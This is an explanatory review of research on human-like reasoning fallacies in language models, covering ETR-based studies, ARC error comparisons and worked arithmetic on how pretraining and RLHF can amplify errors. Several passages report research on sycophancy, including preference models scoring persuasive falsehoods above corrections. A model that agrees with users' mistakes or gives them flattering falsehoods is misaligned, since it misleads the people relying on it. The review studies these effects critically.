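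Itzhak and colleagues also compared text-davinci-003 with GPT-4, on different problems. Their bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how far a model's answers shift when an irrelevant feature is added. A positive score means the answers shift in the same direction as people's do.

| Bias score | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy favoring the dearer product | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Decoy favoring the cheaper product | 0.03 | 0.05 |
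| Preference for a sure gain over a better gamble | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.47 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 was much more susceptible than GPT-3 to one kind of decoy, but less biased on three of the other measures. A general shift toward human-like errors should have appeared more evenly across the measures.

### One answer per problem

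The study recorded one response to each of its 61 problems in each condition, so a single changed answer would move a rate by 1.6 percentage points. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica ran text-davinci-003 with a setting that makes its answers partly random. OpenAI warned in 2022 that ChatGPT's answers could also change if a user rephrased a question or asked it again. Repeating each problem many times would have shown which fallacies a model commits reliably and which it commits only occasionally.

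The number of comparisons also weakens the evidence that fallacies increased. Three measures of fallacies were each compared across three pairs of models, making nine tests. Three of these had p-values of about 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A strict correction for nine tests lowers the threshold to about 0.006, which none of the three meets. This correction is harsher than necessary when the measures overlap, as they do here, but the increase in fallacies is still clearly less certain than the improvement in consistent accuracy from 30% to 59% (p = 0.0017).

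The effect of using famous problems is harder to estimate. A model may have learned either the right answer to the Linda problem or the typical wrong one from an article explaining the fallacy. Rewording some of the problems reduced this risk, but most kept their original wording, and the paper does not report separate results for the two groups.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now settle these points by repeating the study on the same models. OpenAI shut off access to text-davinci-003 in January 2024, to the March 2023 version of the ChatGPT model in September 2024, and to the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026.

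In 2025, Richardson and colleagues, including Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, wrote that the earlier study had found that ETR predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A comparison of three models of undisclosed size cannot establish that. They also noted that the study covered only OpenAI's models, and they then tested 38 models from a range of developers.

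## Does the pattern hold across many models?

Richardson and colleagues posted results for 38 models from 11 developers in June 2025 and published the final version at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Models that users rate more highly had a larger fallacy share, meaning that a larger proportion of their wrong answers were ones that ETR predicts people would give. But they were no more accurate on these problems than lower-rated models, and there was no significant link between a model's rating and its fallacy rate.

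### How the researchers generated the problems

Richardson and colleagues created new problems with PyETR, the software version of ETR. Their program changed the premises in small steps, for example by adding an object or a property, negating a statement, or replacing a named object with "some" or "every". It searched for problems where ETR predicts a conclusion that does not follow. It produced 400 problems, and 17 failed a later check of this condition, leaving 383.

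The 2023 test set also included problems that ETR predicts people will get right. The new set has none, so anyone who reasoned exactly as ETR describes would get every problem wrong. The new set can show whether models make the predicted mistakes, but not whether they also succeed where ETR predicts people will.

To keep models from recognizing famous problems, the researchers placed the new problems in 12 mostly fantastical settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, a sanctuary for magical creatures and a game with an unusual deck of cards. They also chose properties that can occur in any combination. A card can be red and square, for example, but the problems never describe a card as "even", which would let a model use facts about numbers.

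One problem, slightly shortened, is about newly discovered moons and asteroids:

- Moon 2 is not visible to the naked eye, or it is.
- Asteroid B is visible to the naked eye, or moon 2 is.

One problem asks what, if anything, follows from two premises. The first says that moon 2 is either not visible or visible, which is always true. The second says that the asteroid or moon 2 is visible, so it doesn't follow that moon 2 is. Under ETR, the reasoner starts with the two alternatives in the first premise. The second premise also mentions that moon 2 is visible, so the reasoner keeps that alternative, drops the other and concludes that moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, gave this answer.

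The researchers did not give these problems to people. Someone told that a moon is either visible or not might ignore the remark and so have no reason to make the mistake.

### How they marked the answers

Each prompt described the setting, listed the premises, asked what followed and warned that perhaps nothing did. The published examples also told the model to answer immediately, in a sentence beginning "From the premises, we can conclude that". That opening may push a model toward drawing some conclusion, and answering immediately gives it little chance to consider other possibilities.

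GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated each answer into PyETR's notation. It was not given the premises, so it could not adjust an answer to fit them. The researchers checked some translations by hand and found no mistakes. A logic program then tested whether each conclusion could be false when all the premises were true. If so, the answer was wrong, and if ETR also predicted that answer, it counted as a human-like fallacy. The researchers discarded answers that PyETR could not read, and they dropped a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because more than a fifth of its answers were unreadable.

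On this test, "nothing follows" and a repeated premise always count as correct answers. A model could get full marks by never drawing a conclusion, so accuracy measures caution as well as logical skill.

The marking also depends only on a model's answer, not on how the model reached it. In one problem with five premises, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model wrongly concluded that an invented element, darkonium, is not radioactive, an error that ETR predicts. But its explanation included the claim that another element repairs itself and, two steps later, the claim that it does not. The answer counted as human-like, although the explanation looks more like confusion than the shortcut ETR describes.

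### The fallacy share rose with the models' ratings

The researchers measured capability mainly by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings in the study ranged from 1008 to 1408. A gap of 400 points means users should prefer the higher-rated model about ten times out of eleven.

The rank correlation between rating and fallacy share was 0.360 (p = 0.0265). On this scale, 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was also significant for two other measures of capability. For the 19 models with estimates of training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, it was 0.489 (p = 0.033). The other measure was the score on HELM, a collection of standard tests, which was available for nine models.

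A straight line through the Arena results accounts for only about 13% of the variation in fallacy share between models. With 38 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.61 by a standard calculation.

That calculation treats the models as independent, but many are closely related. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral made 22 of the 38. The sample includes two versions each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, along with a model that Nous Research built from one of Mistral's. Related models often share training data and methods, so each adds less information than an unrelated one would. If the 38 models provided only as much information as 30 independent ones, a correlation of 0.360 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

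Accuracy did not rise with rating (r = 0.004). The models got 40.6% of the problems right on average, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the test may have a ceiling effect, in which models bunch near the top score, or that current training methods have reached a limit. A ceiling seems unlikely because three quarters of the models scored below 45%. Another possibility is that more human-like answers offset the gains from better logic, since the human-like answer to every one of these problems is wrong.

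### Reversing the premises

ETR predicts that reversing the premises should reduce fallacies, but in 2023 Koralus and Wang-Maścianica had only suggestive examples of this from GPT-4. Richardson and colleagues gave all 38 models the problems again with the premises reversed and counted how many fallacies became correct answers.

The reversal corrected between 20% and 88% of each model's fallacies, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some of the other 11 made too few fallacies for a clear result. The corrections look large compared with the human results, where reversing the card problems cut errors by only about a tenth.

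However, the two figures are not directly comparable. The human figure is a net change, whereas the model figure counts only the fallacies that disappeared in the reversed order, without subtracting new ones that appeared. The published test statistics seem to have the same flaw, because they match the result of subtracting the corrected fallacies from the original number. Some answers would also have changed if the models had answered the same problem twice in the same order, and the study reports no such comparison.

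The paper's own example of the effect does not fit the theory well. Google's Gemma 2 9B saw these premises about invented psychic powers:

- Reality warping is matter-moving, or precognition is space-bending.
- Reality warping is matter-moving, or it isn't.

Gemma concluded that reality warping is matter-moving, which does not follow. When the premises were in the reverse order and described invented organisms instead of powers, Gemma correctly declined to draw a conclusion. But the reversed problem has the same form as the one about moon 2, where ETR predicts the fallacy, so the theory expects the error in both orders. Either the order of the premises or the new setting may have changed Gemma's answer, but ETR's rule explains neither effect.

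The experiment suggests that premise order affects many models' answers, as it does people's. It would be stronger evidence for ETR if the fallacies had disappeared mainly on problems where the theory predicts they should, but the paper does not report results for those problems separately.

### Did the fallacy rate rise too?

Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rating and the proportion of all problems on which it committed a fallacy. So the study's main result is about the mix of errors models make, and it does not show that better models commit more fallacies.

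The result also doesn't rule out that higher-rated models commit fallacies more often. Since the overall error rate did not change with rating, a rise in the share of errors that were fallacies should bring at least a small rise in the fallacy rate. But with 38 models, any correlation weaker than about 0.32 would not have been statistically significant.

The premise-order results even suggest that higher-rated models may commit more fallacies. For each model, the paper reports a test statistic and the percentage of fallacies corrected by reversing the premises. Together, these figures can be used to estimate how many fallacies the model made in the original order. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, fit 17 corrections out of 25 fallacies. By this estimate, the 19 highest-rated models averaged about 72 fallacies in 383 problems, and the other 19 averaged about 46.

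This is hard to reconcile with the reported lack of a link. Unreadable answers might explain part of the gap if weaker models gave more of them. The estimate also relies on a guess about how the researchers ran their test. Publishing the number of fallacies for each model would settle the question.

In the same estimates, models with similar ratings can differ greatly. Four of the six highest-rated models have estimated totals of 2 fallacies (OpenAI's o1-mini), 25 (GPT-4.5), 65 (ChatGPT-4o) and 110 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). A model's rating would be little help in guessing how often it commits these fallacies.

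### What the Arena rating measures

Arena ratings are a questionable measure of reasoning ability because they are based on which answers people prefer. Users may prefer an answer because it is clear, friendly or confident, or because it contains a mistake they would have made themselves. A model whose mistakes became more like users' own could therefore gain both a higher rating and a higher fallacy share without reasoning any better or worse.

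The result for training compute is useful because it doesn't depend on people's votes. But it covers only half the models, and developers who spend more on pretraining probably also spend more on human feedback, so the correlation can't show which of the two matters.

The study also limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens (words or parts of words) of working before they answered. Richardson and colleagues say this made the comparison fair, because the Arena rating already reflects whatever helps a model perform well. But the rating is based on performance on the Arena website, where models may be allowed to think for longer. If the limit cut some models' reasoning short, their ratings would overstate what they could do in the test.

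The ratings date from April 2025, so the study doesn't cover newer models. Extending it should be cheap, since running all the models cost less than $1,000.

### From the first version to the final one

The June 2025 version was titled *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*. A reader could easily take that to mean stronger models make such errors more often, which the study had not shown. The final title, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, describes the method and leaves out the result.

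The final version also says that it makes no claim about mechanism, and that similar errors alone do not show that models and people think alike. It suggests two possible causes but tests neither. Stronger models may learn from more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or RLHF and similar training may make models reason more alike.

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its evidence. It calls the correlation robust across different kinds of model and says this suggests "a fundamental relationship rather than artifact", but a p-value of 0.0265 from a group of related models is too weak to support that. The paper also says its findings challenge the assumption that scaling alone makes models more logical. The flat accuracy scores support this only for the problems tested, which were all designed to have a tempting wrong answer.

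### Human and model errors on grid puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, November 2026) compared models with real human errors instead of a theory's predictions. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants.

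In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and every other shape blue. The most frequent wrong answer colored the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

The researchers compared such errors by representing them as short computer programs. They started with a program that solves the puzzle and asked a language model to edit a few lines so that the program produced a particular wrong answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched that answer, allowing one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. This produced a matching program for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the models' errors.

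They tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with the OpenAI model set to low, medium and high reasoning effort. They then trained statistical classifiers to tell from the edited programs whether a person or a model had made an error. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier correctly tells which is which when given one human error and one model error. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

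| | Accuracy | AUC against people | Errors from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 0.68–0.77 | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 0.68–0.77 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 0.57–0.63 | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58–0.61 | 64% |
| People | 60% | – | 45% |

The AUC ranges cover three types of classifier, and low and medium effort share one range. The classifiers did not reliably beat guessing at high effort or for Qwen. The more accurate models therefore made errors that were harder to tell from human ones. This pattern resembles the rise in fallacy share.

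Part of this may come from having less data. GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer errors at high effort, and the method could reproduce only 355 of them, compared with 1,565 at low effort. A classifier trained on fewer examples will usually do worse, even if the errors are just as distinctive.

On other measures, the less accurate setups made errors more like those of humans. The most common human error was to rely on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how rare it is. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the programs could reproduce, a share closer to that of GPT-OSS-120B at low or medium effort than to those of the two more accurate setups. Rules that fit only some of the examples made up 21% of these human errors, compared with 20% of GPT-OSS-120B's at low effort and 40% of Qwen's. The human figures come from a wider set of puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but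 it does not suggest that errors become more human-like in every respect as accuracy improves.

The three effort settings use the same model, so the change in its errors must come from how much it reasons before answering. That makes the result weak evidence for the 2023 hypothesis, which is about size and training. Comparing Qwen with GPT-OSS-120B doesn't help much either, because the two models differ in both size and training.

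People and models also had trouble with different puzzles. LeGris and colleagues measured how often people and each model setup solved each of 400 puzzles. The rank correlations between people and the setups were 0.30 to 0.34, while those among the models were much higher, at 0.49 to 0.82. The more accurate setups made individual mistakes that were harder to tell from human ones, but their correlations with people were barely higher than those of the less accurate setups.

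## How could training on human text and human ratings copy or amplify errors?

Richardson and colleagues suggested two reasons why stronger models might make more human-like errors, but tested neither. Models might learn fallacies from human text, or RLHF might push them toward the same errors. Simple arithmetic shows how each kind of training could add errors, and when it should remove them instead.

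### Pretraining rewards a faithful copy

In pretraining, the developer adjusts a model to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next.

Suppose that 60% of the people who write about a certain problem commit the same fallacy and 40% give the correct answer. If the model gives the fallacy a probability of p, its average penalty is

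−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest, at 0.67, when p, the probability the model puts on the wrong answer, is 0.6. A model that put 99% on the correct answer would have an average penalty of 2.77, compared with 0.69 for a model that split its probability evenly. So when most writers give the wrong answer, pretraining penalizes a model for being confident in the correct one.

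The same holds for any mixture of writers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Transcendence* that a model with unlimited data and complete freedom to fit it would reproduce the average of its sources' answer frequencies. Real models fall short of this, but larger models trained on more text usually get closer, so they should copy common mistakes more faithfully, along with everything else. A weak model may commit a fallacy less often than people do only because it fails to pick up what the problem is about.

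This argument depends on the mistakes appearing in the text. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica did not need to assume this, because under ETR a model could learn the fallacies from mostly correct reasoning. The assumption may also be wrong for famous problems. Most people commit the card fallacy, but people who write about such problems are often explaining the mistake.

### Picking the likeliest answer

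How often a model commits the fallacy depends on the probability it gives the fallacious answer and on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses answers at random according to their probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the more likely answers. If two answers differ by a single word, a temperature of 0.7, which Koralus and Wang-Maścianica used for text-davinci-003, raises a 60% probability to about 64%, and a temperature near zero raises it to nearly 100%.

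On another problem, 40% of writers might again be right, but with the other 60% split evenly among six wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 10%, so the correct answer is the most likely one. A model that always picks the most likely answer gets this problem right every time and the earlier one wrong every time, although the writers were equally accurate on both.

On a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of problem, the results would be:

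| | Writers | Model that picks the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 50% |
| Shared fallacy | 30% | 50% |
| Other errors | 30% | 0% |
| Fallacy share | 50% | 100% |

The model is more accurate than the writers and also commits more fallacies. Results changed in much the same way from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with more correct answers, more fallacies and almost no other errors. Accuracy and fallacies can therefore rise together just because a model gives its most likely answer more often, though the resemblance doesn't show that this caused the change from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

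A model that always picks the most likely answer repeats a fallacy only if the fallacy is more common in its training text than the correct answer. If errors were as common in that text as in the laboratory results, the model would nearly always commit the card fallacy. But it would avoid the fallacy about maritima and gram-negative stains, which only about 40% of people accepted.

Zhang and colleagues showed this kind of averaging in chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess site, using only games by players below a certain rating for each model. At a temperature near zero, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions where weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move can still be a good one. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under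 their assumptions, a model cannot beat the best of its sources by matching their average and has to favor the likeliest moves instead.

The model limited to a rating of 1500 did not play above that rating. Players in its training games varied less in the moves they made from the same position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated players compared with 2000-rated ones. If most 1500-rated players misjudge a position in the same way, the most common move is a mistake, and lowering the temperature only makes the model play it more often.

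Human fallacies are by definition errors that many people share, so averaging over many people is a poor way to remove them. The chess result may also apply only partly to reasoning, because a chess move has one standard notation, while people can word the same conclusion in many ways, which splits its probability between sentences.

### How ratings change the odds

In RLHF, the developer first uses raters' choices to train a preference model, which gives each answer a score. The usual version assumes that the chance of raters preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(F) is the score of a fallacy and r(C) the score of the correct answer, the chance that raters prefer the fallacy is

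q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(F) − r(C))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. A "policy" is the set of probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, and the starting model supplies the reference policy, π_ref. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that best balances the scores against the penalty:

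π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the further the ratings can move the model. Dividing the formula for the fallacy by the formula for the correct answer cancels Z:

π*(F) / π*(C) = π_ref(F) / π_ref(C) × exp((r(F) − r(C))/β)

Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives r(F) − r(C) = ln(q/(1 − q)), so

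new odds = old odds × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

Suppose a model commits a fallacy 30% of the time and is otherwise right, so the odds are 3 to 7. With β = 0.5 and q = 0.6, RLHF multiplies the odds by 1.5², or 2.25, and the fallacy rate rises to about 49%. If raters prefer the fallacy only 40% of the time, the rate falls to about 16%. Other values of β give these rates:

| Chance that raters prefer the fallacy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
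|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 49% | 96% |

Pretraining can at most make a model repeat a mistake as often as people make it, but RLHF can make the mistake more frequent. With β = 0.1, if raters prefer the fallacious answer 60% of the time, the model ends up giving it 96% of the time. If raters slightly preferred the correct answer, RLHF would almost eliminate the fallacy. Whether RLHF adds or removes a fallacy therefore depends on which answer most raters prefer on that problem, even if they are right about most others.

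Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes an unwanted behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so their formulas look different.) They also show that the change is small if the starting model is already nearly certain, so ratings matter most on problems where its answers vary. For example, with q = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a fallacy that the model commits 1% of the time would rise only to about 2%.

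Raters don't even have to prefer the fallacy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 50% of the time, a fallacy 25% of the time and some odd mistake the other 25%. Raters can't tell the fallacy from the correct answer, but they prefer the correct answer to the odd mistake 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 65% |
| Fallacy | 25% | 33% |
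| Odd mistake | 25% | 2% |
| Fallacy share | 50% | 94% |

The odd mistakes almost disappear, and their probability is split between the correct answer and the fallacy in the same ratio as before. So accuracy and the fallacy rate both rise, even though no rater favored the fallacy.

These figures describe ideal training, which real training only approximates. The preference model may never have seen a card problem, in which case its scores depend on how it generalizes from raters' choices on other questions. Raters also judge whole answers, so a correct answer given without explanation can lose to one that is clearly explained.

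### What raters prefer

Using the formula requires a value of q for each fallacy. The closest available evidence comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, such as being truthful or matching the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

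If a fallacy had a 6-point advantage, q would be 0.56, and with β = 0.5, a fallacy rate of 30% would rise to 41%. But an answer that agrees with a user's mistake gains on one feature and loses on another, so its overall advantage could be smaller or negative.

Sharma and colleagues then tested raters' judgment more directly with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that explained why the misconception was wrong and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize.

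The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a full explanation of the truth above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. In those cases, training on the scores would push a model toward the false answer.

Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and depends on who is rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons. For each answer, it judged how strongly the answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage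 in which it was the less agreeable one:

| Source of the comparisons | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, and raters should prefer agreement in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter people. They also warn that if most users' claims are valid, raters can prefer agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

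The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims somewhat supports the suspicion that Arena ratings partly reward mistakes users share, but other differences between the answers may explain part of the preference.

None of this measures how often raters prefer a reasoning fallacy. A sycophantic answer repeats something the user has already said, but nobody in the card problem suggests that the hand contains a queen. The raters who judged misconceptions did not necessarily believe them, while most people rating answers to the card problem would probably make the mistake themselves. That could make q much higher for the card fallacy than for sycophancy. But a clear explanation of the king-and-jack case could lower q.

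Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the sycophancy in three openly documented models was present before training on preferences began, so sycophancy in a finished model does not show that raters caused it.

### Predicting a mistake without sharing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting people is a different and harder task than being like them. This is an objection to the imitation argument, in which a model is a copy of the people who wrote its training text. For example, a web page might list the products of pairs of primes, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product.

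Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who knows someone well enough could predict that person's errors and perform them on stage without being as error-prone herself. Similarly, a model that predicts a page of students' answers does best if it can work out both the correct answer and the mistake each student is likely to make, and it could represent the two separately.

If so, a model that gives a fallacious answer may still be able to give a correct one. The fallacious answer still misleads the user, who can't tell from the text whether the model was predicting a mistake or making its own. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect fewer fallacies in response to a plain question, but it suggests that a different prompt or further training could bring out the correct answer.

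Critics who replied to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but objected that this describes the task rather than the models. A real model has limited capacity and may never get close to perfect prediction. It may be able to predict a common error with little computation by using the same shortcut as the people who make it.

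How often a model commits a fallacy can depend on who the prompt suggests is writing. Suppose a fifth of writers are careful and commit a fallacy 10% of the time, while the rest commit it 72.5% of the time, for an overall rate of 60%. A model that can't distinguish the two groups will give the fallacy a 60% probability everywhere. A better model will give it 10% after text that reads like a logic textbook and 72.5% after casual conversation. At a temperature near zero, the better model would almost always pick the more likely answer, so it would avoid the fallacy in the textbook setting and commit it in the casual one.

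A model that fits human text better responds more sharply to context, but it won't necessarily commit more fallacies. Its fallacy rate on a test will depend on which writers the prompt resembles. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar effect in the preference model for Claude 2. When they placed a user's request for truthful answers in front of each conversation, the same preference model selected less sycophantic answers, so it could already favor the truth more strongly than it did by default.

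Prompting a model to imitate careful writers can only help if those writers get the problem right. Most of the physicians in Tversky and Kahneman's study made the conjunction error when judging symptoms, so a model that faithfully imitated physicians would make it too.

The essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) argues that human-looking errors are weak evidence of human-like thinking, because two systems of similar ability may reach the same wrong answer in different ways. One reply to the essay proposed training people and an untrained model on the same partly predictable sequence, produced by a process unrelated to human behavior, and then comparing their mistakes. If the mistakes matched, the model could not have copied them from people, so they would have to come from something that people and models have in common.

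### Mistakes that follow the probability of text

Pretraining also produces errors that people are much less likely to make. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on simple tasks with a single correct answer, such as decoding messages in a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely English sentence but only 13% right when it was an unlikely string of words, even though the decoding procedure is the same.

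GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of the task. It decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in online text, but fewer than 3% for each of the other shifts. Some of its wrong answers were famous quotations, such as "To be or not to be" for a message about a professor who had founded a newspaper. In another message, it replaced the correct but surprising word "chanted" with "changed".

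McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule. The most probable output is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

The left-hand factor measures how well a decoded message fits the cipher text, and P(output) measures how common the message is. P(output) makes no difference when the model has no uncertainty about how the cipher works, because only the correct message fits. When there is uncertainty, several messages seem to fit, and the model outputs the most common one.

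The same effect could produce answers that only look like human fallacies. When an exercise asks what follows, something usually does, so "nothing follows" may be an unlikely continuation. A model that can't reliably solve the problem might then give a conclusion because conclusions are common in text. If ETR happened to predict that conclusion, the answer would count as a human-like fallacy.

These effects are weaker in better models but don't necessarily disappear. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task but was still sensitive to probability. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

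McCoy and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They expect people to be less sensitive to probability than models, because someone who understands one shift cipher can apply the same method to any other. They also warn that tests designed for people can make models seem more human than they are, since such tests focus on mistakes people make and may leave out problems where models make different ones. That warning applies to the 2023 test, where ETR predicted 21 of GPT-4's 22 wrong answers.

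## Which stage of training puts the biases in?

Pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF could each add human-like errors. To separate their effects, researchers have to test the same model before and after each stage. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica could not do this because all three of their models had already been tuned. Itzhak and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and found that tuning usually increased the biases they measured. Later experiments suggest that the effect of tuning depends heavily on the base model, meaning the pretrained model before any tuning.

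### Base models and their tuned versions

Itzhak and colleagues tested the decoy effect, belief bias and the certainty effect, which is the preference for a guaranteed gain. One of their problems has two versions. In the first, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the second, both chances are four times as high, so the options are an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Someone with consistent preferences should choose the same prize both times, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 when it is certain.

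The bias score is the share of problems on which the model picks a target answer when the distracting feature is present, minus the share when it is absent. If a model picks a $3,000 prize in 90% of cases when the prize is certain and in 70% when it is a gamble, the score is 0.20.

For belief bias, the target is the correct answer. On valid arguments, the score measures how much more often a model accepts a believable conclusion than one about made-up things such as "zint". On invalid arguments, it measures how much more often the model rejects an unbelievable conclusion than one about made-up things. Belief favors the correct answer in both cases. A high score therefore shows that a model relies on belief, but the score does not count wrong answers, so it is not a fallacy rate.

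| Model | Tuning | Decoy, dearer product | Decoy, cheaper product | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
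| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The scores for certainty and belief rose with tuning in every family, although the rise in certainty from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. (Text-davinci-003 scored 0.43 on certainty in the comparison with GPT-4 because those prompts included an example question.)

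Text-davinci-003 scored higher than davinci on all five measures. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica used text-davinci-003 as their starting point and called it GPT-3, so their study may have missed a large earlier increase.

RLHF may explain why the certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67 between the two tuned GPT-3 models. But OpenAI did not publish everything that differed between them, and the belief scores rose much less. The T5 and Mistral comparisons are better evidence about instruction tuning because they didn't involve RLHF.

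The decoy results don't follow the same pattern. Davinci almost always chose the last option, whatever it was, which produced its negative scores. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time even without a decoy, so adding one could not make that product more popular. It also sometimes chose the decoy itself. Flan-T5's score of −0.18 therefore doesn't show that it resisted the decoy.

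The researchers also scored tuned models on the answers they wrote, but base models on the probabilities of listed answers, corrected for how likely each answer was to follow the bare word "Answer:". A small trial of this correction on tuned models gave similar results, so the correction itself probably doesn't explain the gap.

A base model might still score near zero for bias because it doesn't understand the question and answers at random, which shows no bias. On the belief problems, the more accurate GPT-3 models were also more biased. But GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time, was less biased than either tuned GPT-3 model.

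The researchers also put unrelated example questions in the prompt, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. The certainty score of the Mistral base model rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. So this base model could show the bias without tuning. The other base models still had low scores.

Itzhak and colleagues also compared two sizes of Flan-T5. The 11-billion-parameter version had higher scores than the 3-billion one for the cheaper decoy, certainty and valid arguments, but lower scores for the more expensive decoy and invalid arguments. They give contradictory explanations for the drop on invalid arguments, writing in one passage that the larger model did better on made-up arguments and in another that it did worse. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend.

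### Swapping the tuning data

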